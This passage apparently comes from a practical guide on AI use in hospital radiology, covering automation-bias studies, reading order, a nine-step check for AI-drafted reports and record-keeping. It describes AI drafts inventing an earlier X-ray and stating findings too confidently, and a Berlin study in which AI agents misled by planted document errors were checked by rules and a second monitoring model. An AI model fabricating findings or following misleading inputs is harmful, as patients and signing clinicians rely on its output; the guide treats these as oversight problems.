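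Experience protects readers less when the software misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it. Their eyes also paused slightly less often with the software, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so a less active search probably explains only part of the fall.

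The same readers dismissed more false alarms in the second session. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked. Because they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, some of the missed cancers may reflect a general reluctance to recall women in that session.

Marks also draw attention away from the rest of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. This is efficient when the marks are right, but any cancer the software misses is in the part of the image that gets less attention.

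AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a British study's conclusion that vendors should tune their software to miss fewer cancers, because human readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. That advice suits readers with 14 years' experience, but in a district hospital a more sensitive setting could reduce missed disease but add false diagnoses. It could also slow the work, since the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

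### How often readers follow wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

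| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good AI advice with bad AI advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

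According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), experience helped readers mainly when the AI suggested too high a category. When the suggested category was too low, experts were as likely to be misled as other readers. A hospital should not assume that a senior reader will notice when the software wrongly clears an image.

Doctors in Pakistan also followed flawed AI advice in a randomised trial in 2025, although the trial was not about imaging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. About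 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because only half the recommendations contained errors, scores on those cases probably fell by about twice the average difference of 12 points.

Other readers have followed wrong advice much less often. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), a study of prenatal ultrasound, radiologists followed the software in only 9.8% of the cases where it was wrong.

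Readers can also trust software too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average gained nothing from them. The radiologists did perform better when they had contextual information that the software lacked. Hospitals should therefore improve their request forms before they buy software, since adding a line about the patient's symptoms costs almost nothing.

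A colleague's opinion can sway a radiologist as much as an AI result can. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second radiologists reviewed an opinion from either AI or another radiologist, and were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from AI. A senior who countersigns a junior's report can be swayed in the same way, and should look at the image before reading the report.

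### AI-first, reader-first and reading twice

A hospital can arrange the reading in three main ways. In AI-first reading, the software's result is on the screen when the clinician opens the image. In reader-first reading, the clinician records a short impression, then reveals the result and may revise the impression. In the third arrangement, the clinician completes a full reading alone, then searches the image again with the software's marks visible.

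| | AI-first | Reader-first | Reading twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on time | 11 seconds less per lung CT, but 14 or 15 more per brain scan | Same as AI-first in a test on dog X-rays | 78 seconds more per lung CT |
| Accuracy when AI is wrong | 62% on dog X-rays | 66% on dog X-rays | Not measured in that test |
| Independence of the first judgement | None | Good, if the reader really looks before recording it | Best, since the reader completes a full search |

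The lung CT times come from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis, and neither difference was statistically significant. The brain scan times come from *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, which timed one junior and one senior radiologist. A pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), suggests why AI-first reading isn't always faster. Readers found the lesion sooner when the marks were visible from the start, but spent longer on the whole image.

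*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few direct tests of reading order. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI results immediately, and eight recorded a provisional reading first. The AI-first group accepted 71% of the findings that the software flagged, compared with 65% in the reader-first group. On findings where experts usually agree, the reader-first group was more accurate when the software was wrong (66% against 62%) but slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Because the software was right far more often than wrong, the reader-first group was no more accurate overall.

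Reading first protected the readers' judgement, but it also made them less willing to correct their mistakes. The reader-first group revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the software disagreed, although the software was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion on a disagreement.

A newer study using images from human patients found almost no difference between the two orders. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the software's recommendations shifted by one category. When readers saw the AI result first, they followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it second, they wrongly changed a correct first impression in 33.9%. The difference was four readings out of 180, far too few to favour either order. Half the women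 had cancer and the software's error rate was unusually high, so neither percentage predicts how often this would happen in routine work.

Reading order therefore seems to matter less than what the reader does after disagreeing with the AI. Recording a first impression before seeing the AI result helps mainly by making the disagreement visible. A reader who sees the AI result first may never know that they would otherwise have called the X-ray normal.

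### Testing the remedies

A randomised trial, again with written cases, gives some support for showing the software's confidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained doctors received six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a traffic light and accuracy rating for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

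The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light was probably more useful, because a general error rate does not show which case is wrong. The light also combined ratings from three different language models, which makes it closer to a second opinion than to one program's rating of its own answer. A hospital that displays the score from a single chest X-ray tool would not get the same benefit. Signers also need to know that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of disease (Pesapane, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*).

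Warning readers that the AI may be wrong is less effective than controlling when they see its result. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed an AI system's wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the six-radiologist study, heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the software roughly halved the share of wrong advice that readers followed, to 17.8% for AI-first and 17.2% for AI-second reading. But the heatmap session always came last, when readers had already seen the cases twice. The researchers had also altered the recommendations. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered analysis, they could have exposed errors that a real program's heatmap would repeat. In a randomised study that *Human–AI interaction and collaboration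 in radiology* cites, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not reverse the loss.

The conflict may arise partly because some explanations take more work to check than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A doctor can check a box around a suspected nodule in seconds, but checking an explanation for a false all-clear means searching the whole image, which is no less work than reading it without AI.

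Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically has not been enough by itself. All 44 doctors in the first Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered this, and many still made mistakes. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Training in radiology may protect readers more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, automation bias was much weaker among those with more training, though the cases were again written descriptions.

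Hiding the marks until the reader has recorded an impression has better general support. *AI Watchdog* summarises research in which making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. However, three measures of this kind did not reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, and the effect among the veterinary radiologists was small, so expectations should be modest. Still, hiding the marks takes little effort, and the recorded impression may also help the signer if a case reaches court.

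Dratsch has suggested that making users feel accountable for their decisions would reduce the bias (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*). If so, a signature might improve the reading as well as show who is responsible for it. This is plausible, especially as readers in an experiment are not responsible for a real patient, but Dratsch was giving advice, not reporting a tested result.

### Ready but hidden

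The RCR's 2026 consultation draft says that AI results should be ready before anyone starts reading, but that trainees should form an independent interpretation before they see any AI analysis. A hospital can do both by storing the result and hiding it until the trainee has formed an interpretation. The draft favours marks in a separate layer that the reader can switch on and off. It warns against "secondary capture", a copy of the image with the marks permanently drawn on it, because a trainee cannot "unsee" them.

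The draft's technical appendix nevertheless accepts secondary capture for now. A hospital that relied only on the appendix when buying software might not be able to turn off the AI's marks. Its readers could still open the original image first, but a tired doctor could go straight to the marked copy. Buyers should ask for a demonstration, on their own PACS, that the marks can be turned off.

The reporting queue can also reveal the AI result too early. The draft calls for the queue to list AI findings, such as a fracture or lung nodule, so that radiologists can sort by them. A trainee who picks an examination labelled "lung nodule" has seen the software's opinion before opening the image. The hospital can let the software set the order of the queue but hide the label until the reader has recorded an impression. It would need to hide any draft report until then too. A high position in the queue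 would still suggest an abnormality, but it wouldn't show the type or location.

The draft gives only trainees this protection and relies on qualified radiologists to challenge the software. The British eye-tracking results suggest that this is too optimistic. The trainee rule is the better model for a district hospital anyway, because the medical officer there usually has less training in reading images than a British radiology trainee.

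Waiting for the AI to finish before anyone reads the image is harder where the connection is unreliable. If an upload stalls, a feverish child's X-ray could go unread until the fault is fixed. A reader-first hospital can let the doctor read the X-ray immediately, treat the patient, and look at the AI result when it arrives. Somebody must then check late results and call the ward if one changes the report.

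### When one inexperienced doctor reads everything

Doctors without radiology training may gain the most from AI. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports that emergency specialists gained 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung. It also warns that the junior doctors who benefit most from correct alerts can also be harmed most by wrong ones.

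For such a doctor, reading the X-ray before seeing the AI result could be worse than trusting the software. Suppose the doctor alone would miss 30 of every 100 abnormal X-rays and the software would miss 5. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated and that a radiologist would settle any disagreement correctly.

| What the doctor does | Abnormal X-rays missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Reads first, then revises as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did | About 29 |
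| Accepts whatever the software shows | 5 |
| Reads first, and sends every disagreement to a radiologist | 1 or 2 |

The last figure is optimistic because doctors and software often misread the same faint shadows. The doctor's independent reading is useful mainly if the hospital has a rule for resolving disagreements with the software. Without one, an inexperienced doctor who sticks to their first reading loses most of the software's benefit.

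Referring every disagreement also costs money. If the doctor wrongly suspected disease in 30 of 100 normal X-rays and the software independently did so in 25, they would disagree on about 40 of them. A clinic with 60 X-rays a day, 20 of them abnormal, would have about 22 disagreements to refer, 16 of them on normal X-rays. At 200 rupees each, the lowest Indian price for a remote report, the referrals would cost 4,400 rupees a day. A clinic that cannot afford this could have the doctor look again first, and refer only the cases where doubt remains and the answer would change treatment.

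| Doctor's first impression | Software's result | What the doctor does next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Signs, unless the patient's condition suggests otherwise |
| Normal | Abnormal | Looks again at the marked area; refers if still unsure |
| Abnormal | Normal | Keeps the finding in the report and refers |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Checks that both mean the same finding, then searches the rest of the image |

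The third row matters most, because the doctor has seen something and the software's result makes it easy to dismiss. The table assumes the software checks for more than tuberculosis.

The first impression can be one line, such as "right lower shadow, ?pneumonia". Writing 60 of these at ten seconds each takes ten minutes. The system should lock the entry before it reveals the AI result, or doctors in a hurry will fill it in afterwards. Where the software cannot do this, a paper form works nearly as well if the radiographer collects it before opening the result.

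Suspected emergencies need an exception. If the software flags a collapsed lung, for example, it should alert the doctor at once, even though the doctor's reading will then no longer be independent.

### How skills may fade

A doctor who always sees the AI's marks first gets little practice in searching an image alone. For a trainee, the greater danger is never acquiring that skill. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that an alert at the top of the queue deprives a trainee of a first reading without hints, and says this may weaken search habits. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the wrong-advice experiments provide.

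Such a loss is hard to detect in routine use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed the introduction of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, and found that disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply after deployment. The radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Agreement rates alone cannot show whether they had correctly learned that the tool was good or had stopped questioning it.

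Roy and colleagues cite a mammography study in which older CAD software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. A hospital's best reader may therefore need the software least and should be free to work without it.

Fading skills matter more in a low-resource hospital because the software is more likely to stop working. When the connection fails or the licence lapses, the doctor has to read images without the software, perhaps after a year of reading with its marks. A hospital can prepare by having each signer read some images every month with the AI result hidden throughout, and comparing those readings with a radiologist's. Signers should also log each disagreement with the software in one line, as Pesapane recommends. Where junior doctors leave after short contracts, their replacements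 can use the log to learn the software's known mistakes and find images to practise on.

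## Checking, editing and signing an AI-drafted report

A draft report is harder to question than a box on an image because it reads like finished work. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, tested a program that writes chest X-ray reports. Radiologists with 8 to 15 years' experience struggled to tell its unedited drafts from published reports by style, but rated the drafts' quality at only 3.22 out of 5. A signer therefore cannot judge whether a draft is correct by how fluently it is written.

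Some drafts may sound like the person who will sign them, and people tend to skim text that sounds like their own. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, describes a drafting model tested in the United States that receives the radiologist's name along with the image, presumably so that the wording suits them.

### A draft with three mistakes

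Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to a district hospital with a fever and ten days of pain on the left side of her chest. The request asks about pneumonia, and she has never had a chest X-ray before. The image shows a little fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion) and a faint shadow at the top of the right lung, partly behind the collarbone. The software drafts this report:

> Comparison: previous chest X-ray. Small right pleural effusion, unchanged. The lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. Impression: stable small right pleural effusion. No pneumonia.

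The draft puts the fluid on the wrong side, refers to an earlier X-ray that doesn't exist and leaves out the shadow. Together these mistakes change the diagnosis. New fluid with a shadow at the top of a lung could well be tuberculosis, whereas old, unchanged fluid beside clear lungs seems to need little attention. A doctor who decided to drain the fluid could also put a needle into the wrong side of her chest.

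### Nine checks before signing

The signer needs the original image, the request and any earlier images. If the software allows it, the draft should stay hidden until the third check is complete.

1. Confirm the patient and the examination. The name, hospital number, body part and date on the image should match the request and the draft. A report can describe an image perfectly and still be in the wrong patient's file.

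2. Judge the image quality. The whole chest should be in the frame, the patient should be facing straight ahead, and the side marker (the letter L or R that the radiographer places on the image) should be visible. Software may write a confident draft from a poor image. If the image can't answer the question, the signer should ask for a repeat and discard the draft.

3. Search the whole image. Signers miss less if they follow the same route each time, for example from the tops of the lungs down to the diaphragm, then the heart, the area behind it, and the bones. They then write one line. Here it is "L effusion, ?shadow R apex".

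4. Compare each drafted statement with the image. The side marker shows that the fluid is on the left, and the heart, which usually lies towards the left, confirms that nobody has flipped the image. The signer changes "right" to "left" in both places, because correcting only the findings would leave the impression wrong. "The lungs are clear" has to go too.

5. Look for findings the draft omits. The shadow is in the signer's own line but not in the draft. Rereading the draft would never have revealed it, which is the main reason to search the image first.

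6. Check every comparison. Words such as "unchanged", "stable", "new" and "larger" all imply an earlier image. The signer should open that image and check its date. The hospital has none for this woman, so the signer deletes "unchanged" and "stable" and writes "No earlier images available".

7. Check that the report fits the clinical question. Fluid on the right would not explain pain on the left, so this check offers a second chance to catch the wrong side. The signer should not invent a finding to match the symptoms. If the image doesn't explain them, the report should state that plainly.

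8. Pass on anything urgent. The signer telephones the treating doctor and records the name and time. A collapsed lung justifies a call before any editing. Possible tuberculosis should also prompt a call the same day, before the patient spends the night on a crowded ward.

9. Read the final text once more and sign. Signers who cannot confirm an important statement should mark the report as a limited reading or send it to a radiologist.

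The signed report might then read:

> Small left pleural effusion. Faint shadow at the top of the right lung, partly behind the collarbone. Heart size is normal. No earlier images available. Impression: possible tuberculosis. Suggest sputum test and radiologist review. Discussed with Dr Mensah by telephone, 14:20.

This order of checks is based on reasoning about how mistakes happen, because the trials described below tested drafts and did not test checklists. A hospital could shorten some of the checks for simple examinations, but not the independent search.

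### The mistakes to expect

An omission from a draft, like a missing mark on an image, gives the signer nothing to check. The missed finding can be urgent, as Huang and colleagues' results show. Their system searched the AI drafts of 97,651 radiographs for collapsed lungs that needed an urgent call. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases identified in the radiologists' final reports. The radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, whereas the drafts reported no significant collapse. A signer who checked only the sentences in those drafts would have had to notice that a reassuring statement was false.

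Drafts can also include findings that clinicians miss. In the same study, an emergency department sent a patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung, then called the patient back six hours later. The system had detected the collapsed lung, but the researchers were running it without showing its alerts to clinicians.

Drafting programs also get details wrong, such as the side, size or date of a finding, and they may state a finding as certain when the image leaves it in doubt. Bai and colleagues noticed that junior radiologists who worked from drafts changed phrases like "possible bilateral bronchitis" to "bilateral bronchitis". They regard this as a gain in confidence, but it is a gain only if the patient had bronchitis. A treating doctor who reads the firmer version has less reason to consider other causes.

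Their program was weaker on fractures and on thickening of the lining around the lungs. The researchers suggest that these signs can be subtle and that some were rare in the training images. The program also shrinks each X-ray to 384 by 384 pixels, far below its original resolution, which may erase a fine fracture line. The signer should therefore check the bones on the full-size image, even when the draft is clear about them.

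### How the trials tested drafting

Most of the evidence comes from large or well-funded hospitals. Huang and colleagues studied a 12-hospital academic system in the United States between November 2023 and April 2024. They compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they used the software. Bai and colleagues randomly assigned six junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without AI drafts. For each of 297 patients, one junior from each group wrote a report, and senior radiologists then revised and signed the reports.

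*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment in which one radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. The researchers had a language model write simulated drafts from the scans' original reports and insert one to three errors in half of the drafts.

Two other studies tested software that does less of the writing. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues asked eight radiologists in Singapore to report 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week gap, to report the same X-rays from a queue that AI had sorted by urgency. In the second round, the radiologists accepted or rejected each finding the software suggested, and the system put the accepted ones into a template. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on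 Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals, from before and after each hospital installed software that detects lung nodules and writes text about them.

| Study | Time per report without AI | Time with AI | Was accuracy measured? | Funding and interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, United States | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | Yes, in 800 reports | No funder listed; eight authors report patents or applications |
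| Acosta and colleagues, experiment | 573 seconds (median) | 435 seconds (median) | Yes, in 59 reports | No funder listed; four authors work part-time for an AI radiology company |
| Bai and colleagues, China | 146.6 seconds | 119.4 seconds | Yes, by expert ratings | Public research grants |
| Sridharan and colleagues, Singapore | 2 minutes (median) | 32 seconds (median) | No | Government funds paid for the software |
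| Liu and colleagues, Beijing | 9.2 minutes at one hospital, 6.1 at the other | 6.6 minutes in the second year, 7.2 in the first | No | Public grant; first author also works for a technology company |

### How much time drafts save

The American and Chinese studies both found that drafts saved a little under half a minute per X-ray. A hospital can reasonably plan with that figure, although neither study settles it. The American radiologists chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often on easy images. Radiologists in the same system who did not have the software did not change speed over the period, which makes it less likely that something else sped everyone up.

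The Singapore result is much larger, but there are several reasons to doubt that another hospital would match it. The radiologists had seen every X-ray before. The hospital's PACS timed the first session, and the AI platform timed the second. The researchers required everyone to use the reporting tool, which some people would ignore in ordinary work. Average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes, but timing started when a reporting session began, so it does not measure how long patients waited.

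In Singapore, the median reporting time for X-rays that the software classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, and a quarter of these X-rays took eight seconds or less. The readers were specialists with at least nine years' experience, and an expert can recognise an obviously normal chest quickly. But nobody can complete the nine checks in 12 seconds, and a medical officer should not treat that speed as a target.

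CT results vary more. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, drafting time for chest CT fell by 28% by the second year, while the time for other CT scans, which the software did not affect, hardly changed. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest CT reports took longer in the first year, though the increase relative to other scans could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the more senior radiologists at Anzhen adapted faster. A hospital should therefore not cut reporting sessions in the first year because a vendor promises savings.

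*Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes another study of lung nodule software, in which the median reporting time fell by more than three minutes. For that to be a reduction of nearly 15%, reports must have taken over 20 minutes to begin with. A hospital that already writes much shorter reports has less time to save.

The effect on reading time also varies between readers. One of the three readers in Acosta and colleagues' experiment took longer on average with drafts, 1,015 seconds instead of 947, although that reader's median time fell slightly. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports similar variation with AI that supports reading but doesn't draft reports. Three of five radiologists became significantly faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per X-ray. Overall accuracy did not improve, and extra false positives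 made some radiologists less accurate at detecting nodules or fluid around the lungs.

### Whether drafts change accuracy

Reviewers in the American study rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. This is the best evidence that experienced radiologists can edit drafts safely, but the reviewers could have missed a small increase in errors, because they all gave the same accuracy score to only 61% of the reports.

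Huang and colleagues also counted later corrections, called addenda. Radiologists added 16 to the reports written without drafts and 17 to those written with them. The similar counts are only slightly reassuring, because radiologists add an addendum only after somebody notices a mistake.

Acosta and colleagues' experiment was too small to show whether errors planted in the drafts survive editing. An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 reports written from drafts and about 11 in 29 written from a normal template. Apart from the planted errors, the drafts contained the true findings from the original reports, so they may have been better than a real program's drafts. The reporting screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which probably made the planted false ones easier to spot.

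In the trial in China, experts gave higher agreement scores to reports by juniors who used drafts, 4.27 against 4.09. With only three juniors in each group, one unusually good reader could account for much of that difference. The experts rated the reports before seniors revised and signed them, so the trial does not show that patients received better reports. A district hospital without a senior reader would be using the drafts without the review that protected patients in the trial.

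Juniors with drafts also diagnosed pneumonia more often, in 55.2% of patients compared with 36.4% for juniors without drafts, a difference of about 56 people. Bai and colleagues did not use CT scans or laboratory tests to check which diagnoses were right. The drafts may have helped the juniors find real pneumonia, or led them to recommend antibiotics for dozens of people who didn't need them. Whether the extra diagnoses were right matters more than the 27 seconds saved in hospitals where the X-ray report largely decides the treatment.

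The editing figures from Singapore only partly show how carefully radiologists checked the software's suggestions. The radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of the X-rays, so they were not accepting everything. They added a finding in only 3.1%, either because the software missed very little or because they did not find what it missed. Determining which would require a separate expert reading.

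### The First Read announcement

The most favourable recent figures are for First Read, Aidoc's program for drafting reports directly from images. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports a comparison of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which had involved First Read.

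| Examination | Clinically significant discrepancies without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The figures come from a company announcement of 30 November 2026, not a published paper. In the article, "peer-reviewed cases" means that other radiologists checked the reports, not that a journal's reviewers checked the study, which the article calls preliminary.

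Blinded review of so many reports is a good method, and if the result holds, this would be the first large study here to show that drafting reduces errors. On CT, the difference is one fewer significant discrepancy per 50 reports. A buyer should first ask whether radiologists chose which examinations to read with First Read, because easier examinations would produce fewer discrepancies with or without it. They should also ask which hospitals took part and who paid the reviewers.

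These figures do not yet justify routine use in any hospital. Aidoc describes the device as investigational and states that the FDA has not cleared or approved it.

### Automatic checkers

Some reporting systems check a draft before the signer sees it or before the report is released. The simplest apply fixed rules, such as rejecting a report that mentions an earlier examination when the PACS has none. Others use a second AI model to check the draft for contradictions or unsupported claims.

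Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, list the problems a checker should look for, including confusion between left and right, missing sections, inconsistent measurements and an impression that contradicts the findings. They work for a company in Dubai and present a design without clinical results, so a buyer can use the list as a specification but not as evidence that such a checker works.

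The draft for the woman with chest pain shows where checkers fail:

| Mistake | Fixed rules | Second model that reads only text | Signer who searches the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented earlier X-ray | Can catch it by looking up earlier examinations | Can catch it if it receives the same list | Catches it when looking for the earlier image |
| Fluid on the wrong side | Miss it, because the draft uses "right" both times | May notice that the pain is on the left | Catches it from the side marker |
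| Missing shadow | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it if they see the shadow |

A second model that analyses the image might find the shadow. But if both models were trained on similar X-rays, they may miss the same faint abnormalities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checks help. At Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, the team gave six AI models simulated radiology paperwork tasks, such as recording whether anyone had told the ward about a finding. In nearly half of the case versions, one document contained a misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter might name the wrong side.

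| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a second model added | 13.2% |

With fixed rules alone, the fall in serious errors was small enough to be due to chance. Rules and the second model together prevented about a third of the serious errors. The researchers deliberately wrote difficult cases, so routine work should produce fewer errors. They also used invented text records without images, so the study cannot show how often a checker would catch a missed nodule.

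False warnings are a practical problem. About two-thirds of the actions that the safeguards blocked would have done no harm. In the simulation the AI model tried again, but a doctor with 60 reports to sign will soon start closing warnings unread. A hospital should begin with two or three rules that rarely give false warnings, and drop any that signers regularly dismiss for good reason.

The Berlin results are also a reason not to trust a statement just because it cites a source. In the misleading cases, 58% of the models' wrong statements cited the misleading document. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want reports to link each abnormal finding to the relevant part of the image, which would speed up the fourth check. They acknowledge that a normal finding, such as "the lungs are clear", may have nothing to link to.

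A hospital without a checker can get some of the benefit from a word processor's search function. In a few seconds, the signer can search the draft for "left", "right", "unchanged", "previous" and "stable", which are the words most worth checking.

### What the record should hold

The final report alone does not show how it came about. If it puts fluid on the wrong side, the mistake may have come from the software or from the signer, and the remedy depends on which. The hospital should therefore keep these items for each report:

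| Item | What to keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Name, version and any threshold | An update can change the drafts overnight |
| Original draft | The full text, before anyone edits it | Separates software errors from signing errors |
| Edits | The final text, or a marked-up copy | Shows what the signer changed |
| Overrides | The AI finding, the signer's decision and a short reason | Explains a disagreement that may matter years later |
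| Times | When the signer opened the image and when they signed | Shows whether they could have read it |
| Disclosure | A sentence in the report about the use of AI | Tells the next clinician how the report was made |

The original draft is the item hospitals are most likely to lose, because some systems overwrite it as the signer types. A buyer should ask for a demonstration that the software keeps it. The American health system's software did this in routine work, logging every draft, every final report and the time each one took. Storage is also cheap, because two pages of plain text take up only a few kilobytes. A year of drafts and final reports at 300 examinations a day would fit on a small memory stick, though the hospital would need to encrypt the stick and keep a second copy.

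Signers need to give a reason only when they reject or add a finding, or change its side, severity or urgency. The reason can be as short as "nodule rejected, nipple shadow, repeat with markers". In the American study, the changes to a typical chest report amounted to 31 words for every 100 in the draft, and 63 for reports on other body parts. Many of these changes were probably stylistic.

The signer should write down the reason for a decision immediately, because nobody will remember the image six months later. The note should describe what the signer saw. A note such as "Disagree with AI" records the decision but doesn't help anyone judge it.

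The disclosure should describe what the software and the clinician each did, for example: "AI software (name, version) drafted this report. Dr Owusu examined the images and edited the text." Brazil's medical council already requires doctors to record AI use in the patient's notes. If the system automatically adds "Dr Owusu examined the images" to every report, the sentence will also appear in reports for which Dr Owusu never opened the images. The system should insert that sentence only after the signer has opened the images, and the signer should be able to change it.

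### Signing without reading

Some reporting systems allow bulk signing, which lets a user sign several drafts with one click. For AI drafts, this removes the only step at which a person compares the text with the image. The hospital should ask the vendor to switch off bulk signing and to keep the sign button inactive until the signer has opened the images.

Neither control proves that anyone looked carefully. A doctor can open an image and close it again, or spend a forced 30-second delay looking at a phone. But the controls do stop a tired person from signing 40 reports by accident or on impulse, and they leave a time record that someone can check later.

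A doctor may properly read 20 images, edit the drafts and then sign all 20 reports within a minute, so the interval between opening an image and finishing its report is more informative than the signing time. Extremely short intervals are worth checking, because they may come from a software fault or from a report that nobody read. Liu and colleagues excluded 6,287 CT reports, 3.2% of their original data, because juniors had apparently drafted each one in under half a minute. They judged these times to be mostly system artefacts. That may be right, and excluding the reports was reasonable in a study of average speed, but a hospital that finds such reports in its own records should look at some of them before it decides they are artefacts.

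Unedited drafts are another clue to how carefully a signer checks reports. A run of normal chest X-rays may need no changes, so one unedited report means little. But experienced American radiologists changed about a third of the wording in a typical chest report, so a signer who has not changed a word in 200 reports probably isn't comparing them with the images.

Shared passwords make all these records unreliable. If a clerk or a junior doctor signs under the consultant's login, the report names someone who may not have been in the building, and nobody can tell who rejected a finding or who needs retraining. People usually share passwords for practical reasons: logging in to the only computer takes two minutes, the vendor charges for each user, or the authorised signer is away and the ward needs a report.

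Banning the practice will not work unless the hospital fixes those problems. It should give every signer their own account, negotiate the cost of enough accounts before buying the software, and set up a quick way to switch users, such as a personal card or short PIN. When no authorised signer is available, a junior should issue a preliminary report in their own name.

If a hospital discovers that someone has signed a batch of reports without reading the images, it should tell the treating doctors which ones are affected and have another clinician read the images. Patients who are still on the ward, and those whose reports were normal despite worrying symptoms, should come first. The hospital must keep the old reports on file, marked as unverified, because doctors may already have acted on them.

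### A paper or spreadsheet version

A hospital whose software keeps no proper record can use a bound book or a spreadsheet, with one line for each examination. The line for the woman with chest pain would contain these entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Examination number and date | 2614, 5 May |
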